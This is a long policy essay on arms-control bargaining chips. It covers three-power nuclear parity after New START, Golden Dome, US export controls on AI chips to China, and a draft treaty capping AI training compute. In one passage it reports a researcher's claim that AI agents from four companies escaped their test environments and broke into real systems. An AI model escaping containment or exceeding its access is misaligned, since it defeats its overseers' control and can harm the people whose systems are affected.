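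Trachtenberg is right that the prediction failed, but the United States was adding warheads as well as the Soviet Union. He quotes Paul Doty, a Harvard professor who wrote in 1975 that multiplying warheads had become "the major occupation of both strategic establishments". Krepon's explanation is that each side wanted to be able to destroy the other's missiles, so every new Soviet silo gave American planners another target. A limit on defences could not remove that motive, but it is still worth having because it ensures that more of the surviving warheads would get through.

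Trachtenberg also objects that equal limits can have unequal effects. New START required the United States to reduce its deployed warheads while leaving Russia room to build up to the same ceiling. He can fairly call the bargain uneven, since Washington gave up more than Moscow did. But this is weaker evidence that the treaty harmed deterrence, because most American missile warheads are on submarines, which are hard to find and destroy.

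Gallagher supports arms control but distrusts the kind of calculation in this section. She argues that analysts present their conclusions about stability as technical when they rest on political assumptions. Missile defence is her clearest example. The theorists who inspired the ABM Treaty thought a thin defence would tempt its owner to strike first, for the reason this section's example shows. Many of Reagan's advisers thought the same defence would deter an attack, because Soviet planners could no longer be sure which warheads would get through. Both effects are possible, and analysts cannot calculate which matters more without a view of what the other government wants.

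She also sees a bias in the method, because analysts tend to assume that more weapons, more intelligence and more freedom of action make a country safer, other things being equal, and that cooperating with an adversary is a risk. This makes the language of stability easier to use against a treaty than for one. The disagreement over MIRVs supports her main point. Miles and the critics of MIRVs use similar arithmetic but reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about submarines.

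Western analysts calculated how many American silos the Soviet SS-18 could destroy and assumed that Moscow had built it for that purpose. Podvig writes in *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021) that there is "precisely zero evidence" that the Soviet Union ever contemplated attacking the silos. If he is right, they were safer than the calculations suggested. But American officials in 1980 had to judge the threat from warhead counts because they could not see Soviet war plans. A ban on MIRVs would have spared them the fear of an attack on the silos, whether or not that fear was justified.

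## Can bargaining chips work among three nuclear powers?

During the Cold War, American negotiators could judge a bargaining chip mainly by its effect on Moscow. China's build-up has changed that, because most weapons that pressure Russia also threaten China. If the United States adds 500 warheads to catch up with Russia, it also widens its lead over China by the same number.

Geography can limit which rivals a chip threatens. A missile with a range of 1,500 km can reach Chinese targets from the Philippines or Russian targets from Germany, but not both. But its owner can move it, which is why Japan objected in the 1980s to a ban that covered only Soviet missiles in Europe.

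A third country also complicates the trade itself. Suppose Russia and China would each gain 10 points if the United States scrapped a weapon, and Washington wants concessions worth 15 points in return. Russia and China could share the concessions and both come out ahead, but neither will give up 15 points alone, and each would prefer that the other make the concessions.

### The parity problem

Some American strategists think the United States needs as many warheads as Russia and China combined, because it might have to deter both at once. Cooper thinks the 2023 report of a congressional commission on nuclear strategy points this way, although the commission gave no number. Russia, meanwhile, wants to equal the United States. If U, R and C are the three countries' warheads, then:

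U = R + C and R = U, so U = U + C and C = 0

If the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States, both can succeed only if China has none. Suppose China has 600 warheads and the other two have 1,550 each. The United States builds up to 2,150, Russia matches it, and the United States then needs 2,750. Each round adds another 600 on both sides, even if China builds nothing more.

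A less ambitious American target helps only a little. If the United States settled for 80% of its rivals' combined warheads and Russia still matched the American total, China could have at most a quarter as many as either. If the United States and Russia had 1,550 each, China would have to stop at about 390. All three can be equal only if the United States accepts half of what its two rivals have together.

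Cooper accepts that handicap in exchange for a treaty. He says arms control is "off the table" if Washington demands to match both rivals combined. He compares that demand to Moscow's old insistence on counting British and French weapons with American ones, which London and Paris always rejected.

Deterrence does not require equal totals, so the problem is less hopeless than it looks from the algebra. In Miles's model, three equal powers can deter one another if enough of each power's force is safe from attack. The United States could therefore accept a smaller total than its rivals' if it kept enough submarines at sea, but the difference might still alarm its allies.

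### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) notes that this left the world without enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s. In practice, the treaty had been failing since Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* (Albertson, 2026) describes the treaty after the suspension as a "hollow shell".

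In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired. Trump called this a good idea, but Woolf (2026), in *Four options for arms control after New START*, found no sign that the two governments discussed it further. Putin had not offered to resume the data exchanges that helped Washington check Russian compliance. Woolf added that keeping the limits might have slowed the American response to China. A limit that made sense between the United States and Russia could thus be a bad bargain for Washington because China had not signed the treaty.

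The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2026 Russia had 5,420 warheads, the United States 5,042 and China 620, according to AMAC's *Trump, Xi, Putin Hold First Nuclear Summit Amid Global Tensions*. The Russian and American figures include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, and Kroenig and Marine give a projection of 1,500 by 2035.

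On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's Xi Jinping held their first three-way summit, in Shenzhen. They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but agreed on no limits, inspections or timetable. Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. On the flight home Trump told Reuters that it was very hard for a country with 4,000 nuclear weapons to say it would give up half, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*.

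The leaders also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had made the same declaration in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, so repeating it offers little reassurance. The promise of a three-way dialogue is more interesting, because China had rejected such talks since Trump first proposed them in 2019.

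### Cooper's chips

Cooper, writing before New START expired, wanted the United States to load 25 to 50 extra warheads onto its Minuteman missiles when the treaty ended. That is at most about 3% of the treaty's ceiling of 1,550. He estimates that American missiles have room for at least 1,760 more, so the small increase would mainly show Russia and China that the United States could add many more. The other steps he proposed would take longer.

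| What the United States would do | What it would seek in return |
|---|---|
| Load 25 to 50 extra warheads, and prepare to load many more if a rival races ahead | Equal limits on all nuclear weapons that each country has deployed or could deploy quickly, at or below present American levels |
| Develop a nuclear cruise missile for the Navy (the SLCM-N), and base conventional medium-range missiles in Asia and more of Europe | Short-range weapons included in the overall limit, and a ban or low limit on land-based intermediate-range nuclear missiles |
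| Explore a new heavy missile and nuclear-armed hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at very high speed | Bans or low limits on both |

Under the proposed treaty, the United States would give up less than one might expect from the list of weapons. It could keep the conventional missiles, and also the SLCM-N as long as those missiles counted towards the overall limit. Cooper thinks the United States needs more regional forces to reassure its allies, so keeping these missiles would avoid repeating the Pershing II problem, in which NATO traded away missiles it had called necessary. But Moscow and Beijing would then get less in return for their concessions.

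Russia would lose the most from equal limits at present American levels, because it alone would have to make cuts, while China could keep expanding its arsenal until it caught up. Cooper thinks Beijing would find this tempting except for the intrusive inspections. He hopes Moscow would accept because its economy is much smaller than America's and it could not afford a long arms race.

The plan is weakest where it tries to influence both rivals at once. Cooper suggests warning China that the United States will start expanding its forces if China comes within perhaps 500 to 700 warheads of parity. If parity means 1,550 warheads, the threshold would be between 850 and 1,050. China could reach that around 2030 if the Pentagon is right and China deploys most of what it builds. By then, Russia might have shown restraint for years, and it would see the American expansion as a reason to build. Cooper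 admits this would be tricky, but hopes it would persuade Moscow to support a three-way treaty.

He is less worried about provoking China, because it is already building quickly and may be unable to go much faster. If Beijing learns that the United States will stay ahead, it may give up on parity and negotiate. This is plausible if China wants parity. If it mainly wants enough warheads to survive an American first strike, a larger American force gives it a reason to build more. Outsiders do not know which is true. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, argues that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape the relationship, more than deliberate strategy does. If so, Beijing could easily mistake a chip for an attempt to gain superiority.

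Cooper also recommends telling Moscow and Beijing privately that an arms race might drive American allies to build their own nuclear weapons. Japan has enough nuclear material for several thousand. China would dislike that outcome, but by giving the warning, Washington would in effect admit that its allies doubt American protection. This seems the most likely of his proposals to weaken extended deterrence.

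Trump has already cancelled one of the deployments Cooper was counting on, the missile battalion for Germany.

### Is Golden Dome a bargaining chip?

Golden Dome could be a much bigger bargaining chip than anything on Cooper's list. In January 2025 Trump ordered plans to defend the whole country against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The Atlantic Council's *For homeland missile defense, think Golden Zones, not a Golden Dome* explains that American policy since 1999 had been to defend against small attacks from states such as North Korea and to rely on deterrence against the two large powers.

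The Pentagon's first steps are more modest. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the first stage would link existing defences by 2028. It would protect against attacks by smaller states and surprise strikes on national leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests should begin in 2027.

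The cost of Golden Dome is in dispute, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system fully meeting Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein says his programme will cost $185 billion over 10 years. The figures cover different periods and probably different systems, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on its design.

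Russia and China have condemned Golden Dome. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, called it "highly provocative" and said it contradicted the link between offensive and defensive weapons that New START had recognised. China accused Washington of undermining stability and risking the spread of weapons into space. In Fox News' *Russia reportedly slams Trump’s Golden Dome as 'provocative'*, Cameron Chell, the head of a drone company, took such reactions as evidence that the project was already "an incredible bargaining chip".

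A bargaining chip also works only if its owner is willing to trade it, and the United States does not appear to have publicly offered to limit Golden Dome. Cooper thinks Washington would consider limits on missile defence only if Russia and China banned or severely cut their most threatening new weapons. His own plan would add new kinds of nuclear weapon only where the United States is behind, and he counts missile defence among American strengths. Trump may be as attached to Golden Dome as Reagan was to SDI.

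Albertson says that Russia and China have turned down earlier American offers of restraint on missile defence. Their objections to it may therefore be partly an excuse to avoid talks. But American defences were much smaller then, so those refusals don't show much about what either country would give up to stop Golden Dome.

Congress may also reduce the project's value as a bargaining chip. Trump asked for an extra $18 billion for it in 2027, but the Senate majority leader, John Thune, indicated in September that Congress was unlikely to provide the money. A rival that expects Congress to stop funding the project has a reason to wait, as with Safeguard.

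### Harm before protection

Critics argue that Golden Dome could do harm long before it could stop a large attack. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, see no prospect of an effective defence against long-range missiles in the foreseeable future. But Russian and Chinese planners have to consider what the system might become, and its huge budget and ambitious aims encourage them to assume the worst. They can respond by deploying more warheads, building weapons that fly around the defences, or attacking satellites. Russia could quickly load extra warheads onto its missiles, while the second stage of Golden Dome is not due until 2035.

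Lamb and Grego also worry about interceptors designed to hit missiles just after launch. These would have to react so quickly that crises would become more automated and more prone to mistakes. In September, Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) likewise warned of an arms race without the promised protection.

Fear of Golden Dome might make Russia or China negotiate, but it could also make them build more weapons. If Washington waits ten years to trade Golden Dome, it may have to use the trade to remove weapons that the system provoked. Trading early would be better, although the United States would have less to back up its threat.

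China would probably gain more than Russia from a limit on American missile defence, because even a modest defence could stop much of a small retaliatory strike. But China is the country least willing to discuss limits on its own forces. If Washington reached a deal with Moscow alone, Beijing would benefit without conceding anything in return.

A partial limit on missile defence might be easier to negotiate. The Atlantic Council paper proposes replacing the nationwide shield with defences around selected military sites, vital infrastructure and nuclear command systems. These would help protect the United States' ability to retaliate without threatening that of other countries. A treaty could allow these defences and ban interceptors in space.

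### Why Russia and China hold back

Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general who once ran the Russian defence ministry's treaty department, considers New START "the ideal". In an interview for *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026), he said that nuclear arms control should be between equals and that China was still far behind. In his view, if Trump wanted China included, Britain, France, India and Pakistan should join too. He also objected to letting Britain inspect Russia's entire arsenal in return for access to a handful of British submarines.

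Buzhinsky's main point was that the three powers do not all aim to deter one another. Russia aims to deter the United States, Britain and France, the United States aims to deter Russia and China, and China aims to deter the United States and India. The American parity problem therefore also arises in reverse. If Russia insists on matching the three Western powers combined while the United States insists on matching Russia, both can succeed only if Britain and France have no nuclear weapons.

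China says three-way disarmament talks are unreasonable while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and that those two countries should make large cuts first. It has instead proposed that nuclear states promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The United States relies on the possibility of first use to protect some allies, so that promise could be a bigger concession than a modest cut in warheads.

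Feng (2026), in *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands*, writes that Chinese leaders distrust American motives and think the United States wants arms control in order to hold back their military. He argues that they have made attendance at talks a bargaining chip of their own. In 2024 China suspended nuclear consultations with Washington because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Trump had still not approved a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan by November 2026, when he wanted Xi's cooperation on several matters, though the delay may have had other causes. This kind of chip requires almost no sacrifice from China, and giving it up removes no weapons from its deterrent.

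### Talks without a ceiling

Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told Newsweek before the summit that the three leaders might agree on a framework for disarmament talks without numbers or deadlines. She thought a commitment from Xi would be valuable in itself. The Shenzhen declaration fell short even of this, since it promised talks about nuclear risks and did not mention disarmament.

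Woolf prefers a similar approach, in which leaders meet regularly and expert groups work on practical ways to reduce the danger of nuclear use. The United States would meanwhile continue to modernise its forces, so her plan gives up less military strength than Cooper might fear, but it does not depend on using fear to bring other countries to the talks.

ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with advance notice of missile launches. Russia already has notification agreements with the United States and China, and China voluntarily told Washington about missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. More ambitiously, the three countries could each promise to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and bombers. China might agree because it is unlikely to exceed that number anyway. But like SALT I, the cap would still let each country put more warheads on its missiles.

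Albertson would return to a legally binding treaty between the United States and Russia, built on inspections and shared information instead of numerical limits. This avoids the parity problem, because Washington could respond to China without breaking its agreement with Moscow. It would also help each side avoid building against forces the other does not have. Buzhinsky's preference for "transparency and predictability" suggests that some Russians would find this appealing. But Moscow withdrew from inspections in 2023, and Putin's offer two years later did not restore the data exchanges, so Washington might need leverage to get even this treaty.

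## Has computing power for AI been used as a bargaining chip?

Two members of President Trump's cabinet have said that the United States traded away a restriction on AI chips in 2025. In return, it wanted rare earth magnets from China for its factories. Neither country gave up a weapon or limited its own work on AI.

### How the controls work

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to sell a controlled chip to a Chinese buyer, wherever that buyer operates. The government can ease or tighten the controls by granting or refusing licences, sometimes without writing a new rule.

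This makes the controls convenient to bargain with, but Washington did not introduce most of them for that purpose. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* separates "foundational" controls, which Washington uses to hold back China's chip and AI industries, from "transactional" ones, which it uses to bargain. Limits on chipmaking machines are foundational, while those on chip-design software, which Washington imposed during the 2025 trade war and then withdrew, were transactional.

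The Biden administration refused to bargain over its technology protection policies. American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) reports that American officials told reporters beforehand that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of AI and complained about its misuse, including by China. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Chinese delegation objected to American "restrictions and pressure". Neither side conceded anything, and the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement.

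### The H20 and the magnets

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, introduced the H20 in late 2023 to stay within the American limits. The chip has too little computing power to train large models well, but its memory makes it good at inference, which means running a trained model.

On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The administration said the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". On the same day Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%. China had just restricted exports of seven rare earth metals and the magnets made from them, which carmakers and defence companies need.

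The United States and China negotiated in Geneva in May and in London in June, after which Trump said that China would resume rare earth exports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Senate subcommittee on 11 June that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths" (Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China’s Critical Minerals*, 2025). On 14 July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised it licences for the H20. The next day Bessent called the restriction on the chip "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London" (Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*, 2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Washington had agreed to resume sales "in the magnets deal" (NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks*, 2025).

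On this account, each country lifted a restriction it had imposed that spring, so neither gained much compared with March. The United States may have got less than it gave, since in September 2026 the White House was still trying to bring rare earth shipments back to "appropriate levels".

The H20 ban probably did not begin as a bargaining chip. Rhodium Group notes that officials first described it as one in July, after they had decided to lift it. They also had other reasons for lifting it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump in person on 10 July, and Bessent argued that the Chinese company Huawei already made an equivalent chip. The ban seems to have started as a security measure and become something Washington could trade, the opposite of what happened with the cruise missile.

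Former officials objected more to the precedent of bargaining over export controls than to the specific concessions. *U.S. and China agree on framework to resolve trade dispute* (Lawless and Moritsugu, 2025) quotes Wendy Cutler, a former trade negotiator, who said that such bargaining would be unprecedented and would let China put the controls on the agenda of future talks. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that China had wanted to negotiate over export controls for more than 40 years. He also asked why allies should restrict their own sales of chipmaking machines if Washington was prepared to trade such restrictions away. Allies have a stronger complaint here than they had about most offers to give up missiles, because they lose sales by cooperating.

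### The H200, which Beijing turned away

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a more powerful chip suitable for training as well as inference. Under rules issued in January, the Commerce Department would review each application. Sales to China could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, an independent laboratory had to test the chips, and the government would collect a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

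Trump said Xi Jinping had "responded positively", but he announced no Chinese concession. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the decision, who said Trump thought the risk was low because Huawei already offered comparable systems. The H200 decision therefore looks more like commercial policy than a bargain with China.

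Twenty policy specialists, including several former security officials, had warned the previous July that giving way on the H20 would weaken export controls in general. Their *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), also predicted that China might ask for more. Washington allowed a stronger chip within five months, but Huang's lobbying seems to have mattered more than any Chinese demand.

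Beijing then restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that by November 2026 about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending on 25 October and then stopped shipping them, without saying why.

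A restriction gives Washington little leverage if Beijing doesn't want it lifted. Rhodium Group also pointed out in 2025 that if Washington allows exports of better chips whenever Huawei catches up, China gets both better Chinese chips and looser American limits by supporting Huawei.

### The tightening of November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November, the day Trump left to meet Xi in Asia, the Commerce Department moved to stop most of these rentals. Its new rule requires a licence for any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide. If each chip performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, 750 chips would perform about 6.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 100 days. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to five countries where Washington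 sees a high risk of smuggling, including Malaysia and Singapore, with an exemption for American companies.

Neither government presented the rule as part of a trade. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures without describing them. Bessent said the H200 would remain the most advanced chip China could buy, so Washington kept its earlier concession in place.

Events before the rule suggest that China had leverage too. American officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on sales to the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, Lutnick weakened an American security control to protect the trade truce.

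The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this before. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the talks with China, so his department now both negotiates with Beijing and shapes the controls that Beijing wants eased.

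### What the two governments have agreed on AI

At a September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the subject in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also extended their trade truce by two months.

Bessent said that when the two leaders met in Shenzhen that November, they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that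 the two countries need to define which decisions must stay in human hands. Otherwise, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

None of these agreements limits how powerful either country's AI may become. Anna Sytnik of St Petersburg State University explained why in Kommersant's *Инструмент не для всех* in May. She thought controls on computing clusters or model training were less realistic than emergency channels. Washington might see such controls as a limit on its lead, and Beijing might see them as an attempt to make that lead permanent in the name of safety. Proposed treaties on training compute would have to overcome both objections. Countries that are catching up usually object to a freeze for the same reason as Beijing.

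### Chips and missiles

| | Missile | AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian use | Almost none | Most of its use, though armies can use the same chips |
| Ownership | The state | Mostly private companies, which need the state's permission to export |
| Speed of growth | A new type takes years to develop and can serve for decades | A leading chip may be several models behind within two years |
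| Taking back a concession | The owner can rebuild a scrapped missile, but slowly | The exporter can stop new sales but can't recover chips already delivered |
| Ease of counting | Satellites can count silos, but mobile missiles are harder | Chips are small, easy to resell and usable from another country |

Private ownership creates the opposite of the problem Hayes described, in which contractors fight to keep a bargaining chip. Nvidia earns money in China only when Washington lifts a restriction, so it lobbies to have restrictions lifted. The lobbying makes a trade with Beijing easier, but the government may lift a restriction without getting anything in return. Because Nvidia decides whether to ship, it can also end a concession that both governments have approved.

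Because chips improve quickly, each concession becomes smaller. The Edge Singapore reported in November 2025 that Bessent called Nvidia's Blackwell chips the "crown jewel", but thought that in 12 or 24 months they might be two to four steps down Nvidia's range and suitable for sale to China. Washington could keep the same lead in quality by allowing sales of only older chips, but China's total computing power would still grow because the chips already sold would keep working.

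Access to rented computing power is easier to take back than exported chips. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November rule applies even to chips already installed abroad if a data centre begins using them to serve Chinese companies on a large scale. Washington could therefore license rented computing power outside China in exchange for a Chinese promise and withdraw the licence if Beijing broke it, whereas it could not take back chips already in China. China might accept the offer only for civilian work, since it would depend on American permission.

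Chips are still hard to count in either case. Proposals in Congress would require manufacturers to verify each chip's location through regular inspections or tracking technology in the hardware.

### Does the trade cost military advantage?

Bessent said in August 2025 that Washington could negotiate over the H20 because it raised no national security issue (Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent Nvidia AMD Chip Arrangement Could Be Beta Test*, 2025). If he was right, the H20 was close to an ideal bargaining chip. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth, so China had a strong commercial reason to want the ban lifted, and the United States would lose little by lifting it.

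The signatories of the July letter rejected this. They expected the Chinese army to use the H20 for autonomous weapons, surveillance and battlefield decisions, and said that China does not separate civilian from military technology. They also argued that the H20 was better at inference than the H100, a chip Washington had banned. Since AI chips were scarce, every H20 used components and factory capacity that could have gone to chips for American buyers.

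Part of the disagreement is about Huawei. Bessent said it had an equivalent chip, while John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese companies mass-produced. Even if Bessent was right about quality, China could not make enough. Rhodium Group reports estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranging from 200,000 chips to 700,000 or more, while Nvidia had shipped more than 3.6 million Blackwells by July. On those figures, the 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong would be a very large addition to China's supply.

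Selling chips on that scale would probably strengthen Chinese AI, and China's army could use some of those advances. The military gain is harder to estimate because it depends on how much a shortage of computing power is holding the army back. But the sales would not change America's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Bessent also gives a reason not to trade too much. According to Infobae's *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026), he said in November 2026 that America's best protection against foreign AI was to keep its laboratories' substantial lead, which he called the country's shield. He said this required constant innovation and access to the best chips. In May he had argued that the United States was in a position to seek agreements on AI with China because American companies were winning.

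Bharath Reddy, a technology policy researcher, sees the AI race as part of the danger. In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, he argues that competition keeps both countries from slowing down, and that fast, autonomous systems could turn an accident or a misattributed cyberattack into a crisis. He also points out that AI agents from four American companies have escaped their test environments and broken into real systems, which an American lead over China does nothing to prevent.

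Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants both to have developers slow frontier AI development and to preserve the United States' lead by blocking chip sales to China. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Beijing would judge such a plan by its effect on the competition as well as on safety. China's foreign ministry has already criticised "threat narratives" about Chinese AI.

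Bessent believes an AI lead protects the United States, and that belief limits what he can offer China, whether or not such a lead can deter an attack. He is willing to sell China chips that are a generation or more behind the latest, but Beijing is keeping most of those out.

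## How would a limit on AI training compute work, and how long could it hold?

The United States and China have bargained over who may buy AI chips, but neither has agreed to limit the training of its own models. The most detailed plan for such a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty in 15 articles. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues think it could wipe out humanity and want governments to prevent anyone from building it until researchers can make it safe, which might take decades. They admit that the political will for this does not exist yet.

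The parties to an agreement would rather limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Computing power is easier to measure. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls it one of the most promising things to verify, because developers can't build the most advanced systems without it.

### Thresholds, declarations and inspectors

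| Size of the training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Developers report it in advance, use only approved techniques and need written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

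The upper limit is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the limit allows, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models but could not train better ones.

To enforce the limit, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days to hand over a register of these clusters, with locations and serial numbers. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Monitors would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors.

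Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so inspectors could insist on slow network cables that make training impractical. Chips might one day report their own use, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that robust versions would take two to five years to develop. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects much more political resistance to detailed rules for AI in mobile weapons. Inspecting data centres could also expose military secrets, as inspecting missile bases can.

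If one country suspects another of hiding a cluster, it can ask for a challenge inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the treaty's executive council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. A veto would look suspicious but wouldn't prove cheating, since Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors when he had little to hide. In practice each government would depend heavily on its own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom the treaty offers asylum.

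An accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. The council could then demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft lets countries sabotage or bomb the data centres involved.

### How quickly could a cheat break the limit?

The time a hidden project needs depends on how many chips it has, how fast they are, and what share of their top speed it achieves in practice, which engineers call utilisation:

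Time = threshold ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

Suppose a government hides 1,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and runs them at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second and reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 29 days.

| Hidden chips | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
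| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would take two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, assuming 50% utilisation and a less precise number format that lets the chips work faster.

Breaking the limit is much easier than gaining a dangerous advantage. With the algorithms of 2025, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP produces a model somewhat behind the best of that year. A hidden project using 100 times as much computation would need to run 1,000 chips for eight years or acquire many more chips. The projects that could do the most harm soonest are also the easiest to detect, because they need the most chips. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything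 below 100 to be quite hard to find.

A government that breaks the treaty openly doesn't need hidden chips, because with a million declared chips it could reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in three days. The draft could prevent this by requiring countries to destroy their chips and close the factories, after which a breakout might take a decade or more. It rejects that option on the grounds that existing AI is useful and monitoring can work. It also assumes that running existing models would not do much to help anyone build superintelligence. That assumption dates from August 2025, and models have become far more capable since, so a treaty signed today would have to include monitoring of how countries use finished models as well as how they train new ones.

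### Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the amount needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train today would take about 10<sup>23</sup> in two years and 10<sup>22</sup> in just over four, when a developer could train it without telling anyone. A 16-chip cluster that now needs two years to train such a model would need about 81 days after two years of progress.

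Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress.

Efficiency still seems to be improving quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. This is the price of using a model, which also drops when chips get cheaper, so it can't replace the older estimate for training. If training did become 13 times more efficient each year, the gap between the draft's two thresholds would close in less than two years.

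The draft would restrict research on better training methods and more efficient AI chips, and let officials lower the thresholds. Auditors placed inside companies and interviews with researchers would help enforce these research restrictions. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, so governments could keep track of many of them. A few people working on a completely different kind of AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to find. The limit is therefore likely to weaken over time, and would weaken fastest under a treaty that only counts chips.

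### A pause with a clock

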